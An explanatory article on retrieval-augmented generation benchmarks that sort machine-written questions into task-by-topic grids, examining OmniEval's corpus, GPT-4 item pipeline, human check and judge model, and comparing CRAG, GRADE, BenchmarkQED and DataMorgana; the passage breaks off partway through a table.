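# RAG benchmarks built as task-by-topic grids, and the validity of machine-written test items

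## What a RAG benchmark measures and what makes a test item valid

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from those passages. A RAG benchmark is a fixed set of questions with stored answers, used to compare such systems. In some recent benchmarks, the questions are sorted into a grid of task types and subject areas, and a language model writes both the questions and the answers. One example is OmniEval, a Chinese finance benchmark with five classes of task and sixteen topics. It takes evidence to show whether such questions test what their designers say they test.

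*A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) dates the method to 2020, when Meta AI introduced it, and uses that first design as the baseline for all later work. A language model on its own has only what it learned in training, so its facts go out of date and it sometimes produces fluent but false statements. With a retriever, the same model can draw on documents that people keep current. The 128 highly cited studies in the review cover specialist fields unevenly, with about 9% mainly medical and under 2% mainly financial.

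### From corpus to answer

In an invented example, a fund company's RAG system searches a corpus, or document collection, of several thousand passages cut from prospectuses and notices. According to one passage, investors in the Harbour Bond Fund who sell within seven days pay a fee of 1.5%, those who sell between seven and thirty days pay 0.5%, and those who sell later pay nothing. A customer asks what it costs to sell after ten days. The retriever compares the question with the passages and sends the five closest matches to the answering model, the system's language model. The answering model finds the right line and writes "The fee is 0.5%".

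Retrieval can fail because all five passages concern the Harbour Equity Fund, whose documents use nearly the same words, or come from last year's prospectus. The answering model then has nothing correct to work from. Even when retrieval succeeds, the answering model can pick the 1.5% line or add a condition that appears in no document. The customer gets a wrong answer either way, but an engineer would fix the two faults in different places, so benchmarks usually score retrieval and answers separately. The answer can also be right when retrieval fails, because the fee was in the model's training data or the model guessed. Brown and colleagues used a RAG tool to help extract data from the papers under review, and warned that it might invent information and that the passages it retrieved might not contain the key data.

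A test item built on the Harbour passage would contain the question, a reference answer ("The fee is 0.5%") that the benchmark uses to score systems, and a pointer marking the source passage as relevant. In a grid, the item also has a topic label, such as "funds", and a task label, such as "reasoning over conditions", which identify its cell. If a language model writes all these parts, it is called the authoring model. Any of the parts can be wrong even when the others are correct.

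### The scores

Suppose a separate fee notice repeats the Harbour fees, and the benchmark marks both the prospectus passage and the notice as relevant. The retriever ranks the prospectus passage second and the notice fifth. A benchmark reports each retrieval score as an average over all its questions. For this question, four common scores are as follows.

| Score | How to compute it for one question | Here |
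|---|---|---|
| Hit@5 | 1 if any marked passage is in the top five, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| MRR (mean reciprocal rank) | 1 divided by the rank of the first marked passage | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| MAP (mean average precision) | At each marked passage, take the share of passages down to that rank that are marked; average these shares | (1/2 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.45 |
| NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) | Give each marked passage 1/log₂(rank + 1); divide the sum by the sum for a perfect ordering | (0.63 + 0.39) / (1 + 0.63) = 0.62 |

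Hit@5 is unaffected by order within the top five, and MRR is unaffected by anything after the first relevant result. All four metrics depend on which documents were marked relevant. If a third document also states the fee but nobody marked it, a retriever gets no credit for ranking it first.

Older metrics score answers by comparing strings. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the system's answer and the reference answer share in the same order, allowing gaps. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the system's answer to get precision and by the length of the reference answer to get recall, then combines the two, usually as a harmonic mean. The result can be badly misleading for short factual answers. If the reference answer is "The fee is 0.5%", the false answer "The fee is 1.5%" scores 0.75 because three of its four words match, while the correct answer "Half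 a percent" scores zero because none do.

Judge-model accuracy is meant to avoid this. A second language model, the judge model, receives the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and decides whether the system's answer is correct. The score is the share of answers it accepts. A competent judge will accept "half a percent". But the judge relies on the reference answer, so it rejects good answers when the reference is wrong, and it also makes mistakes of its own.

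Researchers often use Kendall's tau to measure how similarly two benchmarks rank systems. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. For example, if a machine-written benchmark ranks four systems A, B, C, D and a human-written one ranks them A, C, B, D, they disagree on only one of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With only four systems, four of the 24 possible orderings give a tau of at least 0.67, so a random ranking would score that high one time in six. With twenty systems, a tau of 0.67 would be much less likely to occur by chance.

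### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if it stays about the same when the system runs again, a fresh sample of similar questions is used, or another competent judge does the grading. Validity is about whether the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from the score. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American research and testing bodies (AERA, APA and NCME), treats validity as a property of an interpretation of scores for a particular use rather than of the test itself, so "a valid benchmark" is, strictly speaking, shorthand.

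A test item with a wrong reference answer can give repeatable results and still be invalid. If the answer key wrongly lists 1.5% for the Harbour question, every system that answers correctly loses the point on every run. Rerunning the test would never expose the error, so someone has to check the answer against the prospectus.

Construct validity is the usual term for how well a score represents the abstract ability it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that users and policymakers care more about whether a system can do mathematics than about how it scores on a particular mathematics benchmark. Kearns also suggests that combining many flawed benchmarks can still give a decent estimate, because their errors average out. Averaging works for errors that differ from one test to the next, but if the same model wrote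 all the tests, its biases are in every one of them and averaging won't remove them.

A RAG test needs at least four things before its scores support much of a conclusion. First, its questions should cover the subjects and kinds of work the system will face, in sensible proportions. Second, it needs correct keys, meaning reference answers that are right and complete and relevance labels that miss nothing important. Third, its items have to depend on retrieval, since a question that a model can answer without a passage tests memory. The main worry here is contamination, which is a model's exposure in training to the test items or the facts behind them. Fourth, its results should agree with real use, so that the system with the better score also works better for people who ask questions in their own words.

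A test can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a set with flawless answer keys, spread evenly over sixteen topics, may consist of questions that no customer would ask. The properties also require different kinds of evidence. Experts can check coverage and keys by reading the items, but checking whether items depend on retrieval requires running models without the corpus, and checking agreement with real use requires a comparison with something outside the test.

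### The test blueprint

Exam designers used grids well before anyone tested language models. Their grid, called a test blueprint or table of specifications, crosses content with skill. The main influence on the skill categories is the six levels of thinking in Bloom's *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (1956), which includes example test items for levels such as analysis and synthesis.

Fives and DiDonato-Barnes (2013), in *Classroom Test Construction*, work through a blueprint for a ten-question test on the American Middle Colonies. The teacher lists twelve objectives and the minutes of class time spent on each, 150 in all, and gives each objective the same share of the test as it had of the teaching. Bloom's six levels shrink to two, because sorting questions into six is hard and teachers are busy. Four of the twelve rows look like this:

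| Objective | Minutes | Questions due | Lower-level questions | Higher-level questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the groups who settled the colonies | 15 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Evaluate the effect of the Great Awakening sermons | 20 | 1.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Identify Benjamin Franklin's contributions to Philadelphia | 5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpret a circle graph | 15 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

Franklin drops out, as does one other five-minute objective, and the finished test has five questions at each level.

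The weights come from outside the grid. A teacher can base them on class time. Huff, Nichols and Schneider (2025), in *Designing and Developing Educational Assessments*, give the example of American school mathematics standards, whose guidance split the content 70/20/10 between the major work of the grade, supporting standards and additional ones. A RAG benchmark could weight topics by how often users ask about them, or by how much a wrong answer harms users. A designer who puts the same number of questions in every cell and averages the results has also chosen weights, which treat every combination as equally important. Huff and colleagues want designers to start from the conclusions they hope to draw from the scores and to write down the reason for each choice. They recommend that designers who inherit a finished specification work out the judgments behind it.

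Skill is also harder to identify than topic. Fives and DiDonato-Barnes point out that even an essay question on four causes of the Civil War tests only recall if the class learned the four causes word for word. *Using a Table of Specifications to Improve Teacher-Constructed Traditional Tests* (DiDonato-Barnes, Fives and Krause, 2013) reports an experiment in which students who had learned to use a blueprint could pick questions that matched its subject matter, but had trouble picking questions at the level of thinking it required. RAG grids have the same problem, because a question's wording alone doesn't determine which cell it belongs in. A multi-hop question needs facts from two or more passages, so it stops being multi-hop if a single passage in the corpus states all of those facts.

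*Validity evidence based on test content* (Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, 2014) describes how educational testers check this. It recommends recruiting at least ten subject experts. In the simplest version, each expert says which content area and level of thinking each item tests, and the researchers compare the answers with the blueprint. One rule of thumb is to accept an item when seven of ten experts agree that it fits. The experts can also rate each item's relevance to the subject, which catches trivial items that are in the right cell.

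### What 445 benchmark papers did

Most builders of language-model benchmarks have not met this standard. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, almost all from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445. For each paper kept, they recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its items came from, how it scored answers and what its authors concluded.

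The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were disputed. For 12.3% of the papers, the items came entirely from whatever data was at hand. A typical case is a benchmark that reuses an exam that bans calculators. The exam's numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers. About 55% of the papers did at least some targeted sampling, which means defining a space of tasks and choosing items from it, and 17.1% drew at least some items at random. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark was valid.

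The figures on definitions and sampling are less reliable than they look. Bean and colleagues report in an appendix that two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. The reviewers agreed on whether a paper defined its target only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin flips, and their agreement on sampling method was barely better than chance. The 78.2% figure is therefore too uncertain to rely on, but the finding that many benchmarks have weak foundations probably still holds, since nearly every paper had at least one shortcoming.

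The reviewers' eight recommendations are to define the phenomenon, measure it and nothing else, build a representative set of tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, analyse errors, and argue openly for the benchmark's validity. Several apply directly to machine-written grids. They advise designers to verify the quality and relevance of every item, especially in large or automatically generated sets, and to check for contamination when a language model has written the examples. They also favour random sampling or stratified sampling, in which the designer divides the task space into groups and samples from each. A grid supplies these groups but does not ensure that the items in a cell represent that cell.

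The paper demonstrates its checklist on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. It finds the benchmark generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but calls for more clarity from anyone who uses the same questions to draw conclusions about "logical reasoning".

Language models wrote at least some of the items in 31.2% of the benchmarks, and the reviewers agreed more closely on this figure. RAG builders have several reasons to use machine-written items. A grid of eighty cells with fifty questions each needs 4,000 items, and for each one a person who knows finance would have to read a passage, think of a question and write the answer. Many companies also want to test a system on private documents that no public question set covers. And before a system launches there are no query logs, so the builder has no real questions to copy or to compare with the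 machine-written ones.

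## OmniEval, a finance benchmark of five tasks by sixteen topics

Four researchers at Renmin University of China built OmniEval to test RAG systems on Chinese financial documents. Wang, Tan and colleagues first described it in a preprint (2024), then in a final paper (2025) at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. Both are called *OmniEval* and have the same main result tables. OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed the topics, sorted passages into them, wrote the questions and answers, and filtered out items it judged poor. People then checked and repaired a sample. The researchers published their prompts, so readers can compare what they told GPT-4 to write with the labels on the grid.

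### The corpus

The corpus has six sources. Lengths in the table are as the researchers give them, without a unit.

| Source | Contents | Passages | Total length (millions) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSCF-DB | Database records from BS Challenge Financial, an open financial challenge | 193,774 | 23.6 | 122 |
| BSCF-PDF | PDF files from the same challenge | 3,082 | 10.6 | 3,435 |
| FinGLM | PDF files from a second open challenge | 55,595 | 97.3 | 1,750 |
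| Wiki-Fin | Finance pages from Chinese Wikipedia | 3,367 | 5.7 | 1,687 |
| BAAI-Fin | Open finance text for training language models | 48,124 | 70.0 | 1,455 |
| Official web | Pages from the websites of official Chinese agencies | 58,616 | 45.8 | 782 |

The software toolkit LlamaIndex split all of this into passages of length 2,048 with an overlap of 256, so the end of one passage reappears at the start of the next. The overlap makes a cut less likely to separate a fact from its context, but it also duplicates some text in the corpus. LlamaIndex normally measures length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read, but the lengths in the table are probably in characters, since the average BSCF-PDF passage would otherwise exceed the limit.

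Over half of the 362,558 passages are short database records, but these make up only about 9% of the text. FinGLM makes up 38% of the text. The research group RUC-NLPIR has released the collection under open licences as *OmniEval-KnowledgeCorpus*, so other groups can run their own retrievers on the same text.

### Where the topics came from

To get a list of topics, the researchers gave GPT-4 the name of the field and asked for a "comprehensive and diverse" tree of subcategories. The prompt contained no documents and no questions from users. They then pruned the tree "according to the topic frequency". They don't say what they counted or where they set the cut-off, though the number of corpus passages on each topic is the likeliest reading. Sixteen topics survived, in five branches:

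- **Banking:** retail, commercial and investment banking
- **Investment:** stocks, bonds, funds and derivatives
- **Insurance:** life, property and health
- **Fintech:** blockchain, artificial intelligence and big data
- **Regulation and compliance:** anti-money laundering, compliance audit and regulatory reports

An exam designer would justify each topic by something outside the exam, such as the hours a class spent on it. GPT-4 generated OmniEval's candidate topics from its general knowledge of finance, and the pruning probably reflects which documents the researchers could obtain. Tax, pensions and foreign exchange have no topic of their own, while fintech has three. This selection may suit some users and not others, and the method provides no way to tell which. Its advantage is that a builder can adapt it to another field by changing the field's name in the prompt, which Wang and colleagues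 give as a reason for the design.

### The five kinds of task

OmniEval takes its task classes from earlier work on RAG benchmarks. The multi-hop question below is shortened from one in the paper. The others are invented and use the Harbour Bond Fund passage from the previous section.

| Task class | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | The passage states the answer, and no further reasoning is necessary | What does it cost to sell the Harbour Bond Fund within seven days? |
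| Multi-hop reasoning | No passage states the answer, and reaching it takes at least two steps | What will 100,000 yuan in this product earn over two years at the lowest benchmark rate? |
| Contrast | The answer compares two things and needs information on both | How do the fees for selling after five days and after twenty days differ? |
| Long-form | The answer is detailed and covers every side of the question | How do the Harbour Bond Fund's selling fees work? |
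| Conversational | The question makes sense only in light of earlier ones | And after ten days? (following a question about selling after five) |

Crossing five tasks with sixteen topics gives eighty cells.

### How GPT-4 fills the grid

The process starts with one passage from the corpus. The researchers don't explain how they sampled it, which matters because most passages are tiny database records. GPT-4 receives the passage and the list of topics, and returns the number of the single topic that fits best, or zero if the passage is unrelated to finance or to any listed topic.

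GPT-4 then receives the same passage for each of the five task classes, along with the topic and the rules for the task. It first checks whether the passage is good enough to use at all, and then whether it suits the task. If either check fails, it returns an empty list. Otherwise it writes one or more items, each with a question, a list of acceptable forms of the answer, and word-for-word excerpts that support the answer. The pipeline marks the passage as the relevant one for each item.

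OmniEval has sensible rules for its questions. A question should resemble something a real user would want to know, and it must make sense to someone who has not seen the passage. The rules forbid phrases like "according to the given document", because users don't talk that way, and vague answers such as "positive impact". But GPT-4 has no real users' questions to imitate, so the realism of its questions depends on how well it predicts what people ask.

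Another rule forbids items whose answer is that the documents don't contain the information. The rule keeps out useless questions, but it also prevents OmniEval from testing whether a system reports when the documents lack an answer. This is a serious gap for a bank or an insurer, since a made-up fee can do more harm than no answer.

In the last automatic step, GPT-4 grades each item 0 (beyond repair), 1 (fixable) or 2 (good), and rewrites those it grades 1. It has to give a 0 to any yes-or-no question whose answer is yes. According to the paper, GPT-4 can hardly ever produce yes-or-no questions whose answer is no, so keeping the others would bias the test. A system could do well on them by always answering yes. The paper's main text describes the filter as keeping only high-quality items, so it is unclear whether the rewritten ones go into the benchmark.

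Wang and colleagues justify the filter by arguing that judging an item is easier than writing one. That is plausible, but they don't report how many items the filter rejected or how often its grades matched a person's. Using GPT-4 for both jobs is also a weakness, because if it misreads a fee table when writing the answer, it may well misread the table the same way when checking.

### One passage for every task

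Some of the task classes, especially multi-hop questions, don't suit a process that starts from a single passage. The published prompts show that the researchers saw this problem and dealt with it by changing the task. GPT-4 must write a question that follows a chain of facts through all the passages if it receives several, or a financial calculation if it receives only one. The paper describes the process with one passage throughout, so most "multi-hop" items are probably arithmetic on one passage's contents.

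Both multi-hop items printed in the paper fit this description. In the investment example, the passage gives 4.50% a year as the lowest benchmark return, and the reference answer is 4,500 yuan times two, or 9,000 yuan. The other item asks how many new intellectual property rights the company CICA Security acquired in a type of 5G security technology. The reference answer is 73, the sum of 15 patents and 58 software copyrights.

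The retrieval scores are also evidence that few questions in the human set have more than one marked passage. MAP and MRR are always equal for a question with exactly one marked passage. The best retriever has a MAP of 0.444 and an MRR of 0.457 on this set, and the gap would probably be wider if many questions had several marked passages. A comparison table in *FinRAGBench-V* (2025), a later finance benchmark for visual documents, likewise marks OmniEval as having no multi-page items.

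Calculations are reasonable to test, and customers want them, but a high score in the multi-hop row is not evidence that a retriever can find a second passage after the first has shown what to look for. Contrast questions have a similar limitation. Their answers must draw on several passages only when GPT-4 receives several. If it receives one, it can ask about two fee bands of the same fund, or about two products that happen to appear together. A customer choosing between two funds would usually need two documents.

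Long-form items have a different problem, because the reference answer covers only what one passage contains, while a RAG system reads five passages and may write a fuller answer than the reference. Only the conversational class seems largely unaffected, since one detailed passage can support several rounds of questions.

The process does not force every task onto every passage, because GPT-4 may return an empty list. The synthetic test and training items include 2,246 extractive questions but only 1,517 contrast and 1,516 long-form ones. This difference suggests that GPT-4 did return empty lists for some tasks, or else that the filter removed more items from some classes than from others. The paper does not report how often GPT-4 returned an empty list.

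The two printed items also have smaller faults that a prompt can't easily prevent. The CICA question is filed under "Fintech, big data", though it is about telecoms security equipment. As translated, it asks about "new" rights without giving a date, despite the rule that questions must be self-contained. The investment question doesn't specify whether interest compounds. A system that compounded it would answer 9,202.50 yuan and presumably be marked wrong.

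### The human check

The researchers drew a sample from every cell and had annotators check 910 items against five questions:

1. Does the question meet the requirements of its task?
2. Is it related to its topic?
3. Is it complete in meaning?
4. Is the answer correct and complete?
5. Are the supporting excerpts accurate and complete?

A flow chart turned the answers into a score from 1 to 5. An item with an irreparable fault got a 1 or 2, and the annotator discarded it. An item with a repairable error got a 3, and the annotator corrected it. An item whose answer or excerpts were correct but incomplete got a 4, and the annotator added the missing part. An item that needed no change got a 5.

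The published percentages imply that annotators gave 114 items (12.53%) a 1 or 2, 278 items (30.55%) a 3, and 518 items (56.92%) a 4 or 5. The reported acceptance rate of 87.47% counts the 3s as accepted, although those items, almost a third of the total inspected, contained an error that someone had to fix. Items that scored a 4 also needed additions, and the paper doesn't report them separately from the 5s, so at most 57% of the items were fine as GPT-4 wrote them.

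In the paper's diagram, this check comes after GPT-4's own filter, so the filter missed these faults. The annotators' corrections went into the human set, but nobody corrected the synthetic set, which presumably has the same kinds of faults.

### How many items there are

Wang and colleagues put the human set at 1.7k items, and the counts for its eighty cells add up to 1,756, but the inspection left only about 796 usable items out of 910. Counting each round of a conversation as a separate item can't explain the difference, because the four non-conversational task classes alone have 1,296 items. The annotators may have scored small batches rather than single items, since GPT-4 returns its items in lists, or they may have corrected more items after working out the acceptance rate. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so some items in the human set may not have gone through the check described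 above. The name "human-annotated" can also mislead, because GPT-4 wrote the questions and people selected and corrected them.

The size of the synthetic set is unclear for another reason. OmniEval reports 11.4k synthetic test items, with a further 3k "split out" for training, but the cell counts add up to 7,919 test items and 3,482 training items, or 11,401 in total. The 11.4k figure therefore appears to include the training items, which would leave about 7,900 for testing.

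These items are spread unevenly across tasks and topics. Conversational questions make up 38% of the synthetic test set and contrast questions 13%. Stocks have 1,060 items and regulatory reports 227. The human set is much more even, with around 20 items in most cells. The usual overall score, an average over items, gives the most weight to the cells that GPT-4 filled most easily. OmniEval does not justify weighting conversations about the stock market more heavily than, for example, questions about health insurance.

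### The scores and the judge

OmniEval evaluates retrieval with MAP and MRR. It evaluates answers with two word-overlap scores, ROUGE-L and F1 (which ignores word order), and five scores from a judge model.

| Score | What the judge decides | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the answer match the reference answer in meaning? | 1 to 3 |
| Completeness | Does it cover every aspect it should? | 1 to 3, or not applicable |
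| Hallucination | Is it both wrong and unsupported by the retrieved passages? | 0 or 1, or not applicable |
| Utilisation | Does it make good use of the retrieved passages? | 1 to 3 |
| Numerical accuracy | Is the calculated number right? | 0 or 1, or not applicable |

OmniEval rescales its scores to run from 0 to 1 and leaves out the cases where a score doesn't apply. Middling answers earn partial credit, so an accuracy of 0.44 doesn't mean that 44% of the answers were right. The hallucination score misses some false answers. For example, a system might retrieve the Harbour Equity Fund's prospectus by mistake and copy that fund's fee into an answer about the bond fund. The customer would get false information, but the hallucination score would be zero because the fee came from a retrieved passage.

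To train the judge, Wang and colleagues took 127 answers from RAG systems and had people score each on all five measures, which gave 635 labelled examples. They used half for training, a tenth for validation and the rest for testing. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. After training, it agreed with the human label 74.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

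Training clearly helped, because the same model with only a prompt scored 62.0%. The claim that the trained judge "significantly" beats prompted models is weaker, because Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model with no extra training, reached 71.6%. All the published accuracies are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests a test set of 250 examples. On a set that size, the trained judge got seven more examples right than the larger model, a lead that another sample could easily reverse. A better argument for the small judge is that it performs about as well and costs less to run.

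A judge that disagrees with people on one label in four can still pick out large differences between systems, provided its mistakes don't favour one of them. On the human set, Qwen2.5-72B has an accuracy of 0.448 and Llama3.1-70B has 0.443, which is too small a difference to rank them by, especially as the judge belongs to the same Qwen family as the leader. The paper gives one agreement figure for all five measures combined, so the judge could be good at checking numbers and bad at spotting hallucinations, or the reverse. According to the leaderboard page, RUC-NLPIR's *OmniEval*, there are in fact two trained judges, one for hallucination and one for the other four measures.

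### Results by task and topic

OmniEval tested four retrievers and four answering models, giving each answering model the top five passages. The answering models all date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems and more useful as evidence about the test.

The best retriever, GTE-Qwen2-1.5B, had a MAP of 0.44 on the human set, against 0.35 for the weakest, Jina-zh. With Qwen2.5-72B writing the answers, using the best retriever instead of the weakest raised answer accuracy only from 0.41 to 0.45. All four models answered more accurately with retrieved passages than without. The systems did poorly on numbers, and the highest numerical accuracy was 0.36. In the investment example, the Llama system had the right passage but still answered 900 yuan, because it calculated the return on 10,000 yuan instead of 100,000.

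Wang and colleagues break the results down by task and topic only in ROUGE-L. These are the scores on the human set, with the best retriever:

| Answering model | Extractive | Multi-hop | Contrast | Long-form | Conversational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
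| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues wrote that most models do worst on multi-hop and conversational questions, which demand more reasoning or a better grasp of context. The final paper drops that sentence. The claim holds for three of the four models on the synthetic set. On the human set, conversational questions are still hard for most models, but multi-hop is Qwen's best class and close to DeepSeek's best. Qwen's multi-hop score is 0.13 on the synthetic set and 0.32 on the human set, while Llama's drops slightly, from 0.28 to 0.25. The same process produced both sets, so the human selection and correction, or the choice of sample, must have changed what the multi-hop row measures. The paper doesn't discuss the difference.

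ROUGE-L is part of the reason these scores are hard to interpret. Extra words lower it, so a model that explains its answer scores far below one that gives only a figure. Llama leads Qwen by 0.49 to 0.26 on extractive questions, supposedly the easiest, yet the judge found the two models about equally accurate overall. Yi's overall accuracy of 0.34 suggests that it finds the answer more often than its extractive score of 0.04 implies. Much of the variation in the table may come from answer length. A breakdown by judged accuracy would have been more useful.

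The differences between topics are smaller. On the human set, Llama's scores run from 0.28 on artificial intelligence to 0.44 on health insurance. DeepSeek and Qwen also do best on health insurance, and artificial intelligence is the lowest topic for Qwen and joint lowest for DeepSeek. Because the pattern holds across three models, the cause is more likely to be the questions or the documents than any one model's training. Health insurance is also at or near the top for all three on the larger synthetic set. Artificial intelligence is no longer at the bottom there, so its low rank on the human set may be due to chance in the smaller sample.

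Wang and colleagues suggest that scores differ between topics because some topics are more common than others in the models' training data. They don't test this, and their data would fit other explanations equally well, such as some topics having shorter reference answers or documents that are easier to search.

The full grid shows a score for each combination of task and topic. DeepSeek's highest score is 0.53, on extractive questions about funds, and one of its lowest is 0.17, on conversational questions about artificial intelligence. OmniEval presents the grid as a way to find and fix weaknesses in specific cells, though these two cells contain only 20 and 29 items.

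### Limitations and later use

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that access and licensing restricted which documents they could collect, which may bias the test, and that the cost of human labelling kept the judge's training data small. They hope to expand both the document collection and the training data. They do not list the origin of the topics or the use of one passage per item as limitations, though these seem at least as important for interpreting the scores.

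Other researchers have mostly accepted OmniEval's description of itself. The survey *Multimodal Financial Foundation Models (MFFMs)* (2025) calls it the first RAG benchmark in finance and repeats its account of the grid. Whether it was first is debatable, since Wang and colleagues themselves credit an earlier benchmark, AlphaFin, with RAG tasks, and another, FinTextQA, with testing retrievers as well as answers. *FinRAGBench-V* lists OmniEval in a comparison table as a text-only benchmark that doesn't require systems to cite their sources.

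The public leaderboard was meant to let the benchmark grow. In May 2025, the result files RUC-NLPIR had posted there were about five months old, so they couldn't have included any model released in 2025.

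## Other category schemes and the pipelines that write the items

A grid can show that a system is weak on insurance questions only if insurance has its own row or column. Some other benchmarks cross categories other than OmniEval's tasks and topics, and one tool uses no grid and draws its categories at random. Designers also use different methods to get a language model to write usable items, and usable multi-hop questions are the hardest to get.

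### What designers cross with what

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark led by Meta, is an older example of the task-by-topic layout. It sorts 4,409 English questions into eight types and five subject domains. The questions came from templates and human annotators rather than a language model. The researchers created 1,984 of them by filling more than 600 templates with names from knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts, such as a film joined to its director. For the other 2,425, annotators wrote questions that people might ask, and the answers came from web searches.

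| Question type | Finance | Sports | Music | Movies | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 466 | 23 | 112 | 519 | 85 |
| Simple fact with a condition | 113 | 250 | 92 | 112 | 122 |
| Set (the answer is a list) | 48 | 93 | 72 | 104 | 86 |
| Comparison | 146 | 85 | 102 | 105 | 98 |
| Aggregation (such as a count) | 69 | 137 | 96 | 71 | 116 |
| Multi-hop | 86 | 64 | 55 | 90 | 87 |
| Heavy processing of the facts found | 26 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 76 |
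| False premise | 85 | 157 | 69 | 96 | 118 |

Simple facts make up 45% of the finance questions and 3% of the sports questions, so a system's overall scores in the two domains aren't comparable. Suppose a system answers 60% of simple questions and 30% of all others correctly in both domains. It would score 43% on finance and 31% on sports, and would appear weaker on sports. Comparing scores for one question type at a time avoids this problem, though some cells contain few questions.

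CRAG covers false-premise questions and failed retrieval, which OmniEval leaves out. A false-premise question might ask for the name of Taylor Swift's rap album, when she has never released one. Each question comes with up to 50 web pages, and Yang and colleagues estimate that the pages lack the answer for 15% of questions. A fully correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1, so a system can lower its score by guessing.

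In *GRADE*, Lee, Kwon and Jin (2025) use a grid that crosses two kinds of difficulty and leaves out topics. The rows are the number of reasoning steps, or hops, from two to five, and the columns are four levels of retrieval difficulty. To fill the grid, they collected news articles published from July 2024 onwards and used language models to turn the factual sentences into a knowledge graph. A path of three links through the graph gives a three-hop question, whose answer is the last item on the path. They sampled 400 paths of each length, and about 200 questions of each length passed a check for ambiguity.

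Retrieval difficulty depends on an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For a question *q* with supporting passages *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the formula is:

difficulty(*q*) = 1 − the lowest similarity between *q* and any *c*ᵢ

If a question needs three passages, with similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, its difficulty is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The formula uses the lowest similarity because the reasoning fails if any one passage is missing. Lee and colleagues then split the questions into quartiles.

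A question therefore gets its column from a measurement made after it is written. That makes the label more objective than OmniEval's task labels, which record what GPT-4 was prompted to write. But the measurement depends on the embedding model, and different questions may be hard for a retriever that works differently.

The two kinds of difficulty seem to add up. When OpenAI's o1-mini answered the sports questions, its error rate rose from 24% in the easiest cell to 57% in the hardest. On health questions it rose from 22% to 64%. Lee and colleagues also report correlations above 0.9 between difficulty and error along the diagonal of each grid. Each correlation is based on only four cells, so it provides little evidence of how regular the increase is.

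The number of hops in the graph can also differ from the number of passages a system must find. One printed two-hop question combines the facts that the actor Matthew Perry had high levels of ketamine in his blood and that these levels led to respiratory depression, but a single news report could easily state both.

Microsoft's *BenchmarkQED*, a set of testing tools from 2025, has a two-by-two scheme. One side is scope. The answer to a local question is in a few stretches of text, while a global question requires much of the corpus. The other side is source, meaning what the authoring model started from. These examples, some of them shortened, come from a collection of health news:

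| | Written from sampled text | Written from an imagined user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Why are junior doctors in South Korea striking? | What does the Alaskapox virus mean for public health in Alaska? |
| Global | What are the key public health challenges, and the responses to them? | Which public health initiatives target underserved communities? |

The approach in the right-hand column builds on *From Local to Global* (2024), the paper that introduced Microsoft's GraphRAG system. A language model proposes who might use the corpus and for what purpose, then writes questions to fit those uses. OmniEval's questions all start from a passage, so they can only cover what a passage answers. Questions that start from a user's task avoid this restriction, although the user is also model-generated.

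There is some evidence that scope matters. Microsoft generated 50 questions per class and found that competing methods did relatively better on the classes they were designed for, with ordinary similarity search, for instance, stronger on local questions. Microsoft's LazyGraphRAG won all 96 comparisons with other methods, but this result is less persuasive because Microsoft built both the system and the test.

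The scheme also makes answers harder to check. According to Microsoft's *Welcome to BenchmarkQED*, the tools write no reference answers. A judge model compares two systems' answers, or checks one answer against short factual statements called assertions. The question generator writes assertions only for questions that start from text, so the questions closest to a user's needs have no automatic answer key.

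### Drawing categories by probability

A full grid becomes unmanageable as a designer adds categories. Five tasks, sixteen topics, four styles of phrasing and three kinds of user would make 960 cells. DataMorgana, a tool from the Technology Innovation Institute, instead draws a random combination of categories for each item. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

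The person setting up the test defines several categorisations, such as phrasing or type of user. Each consists of mutually exclusive categories, and each category has a plain-language description and an optional probability. The example below applies DataMorgana's general-purpose question categories to the Harbour Bond Fund. The fund, users and probabilities are invented.

| Categorisation | Categories and probabilities | Drawn for this item |
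|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Short fact 0.6, open-ended 0.4 | Short fact |
| Premise | Direct 0.7, with a premise about the user 0.3 | With a premise |
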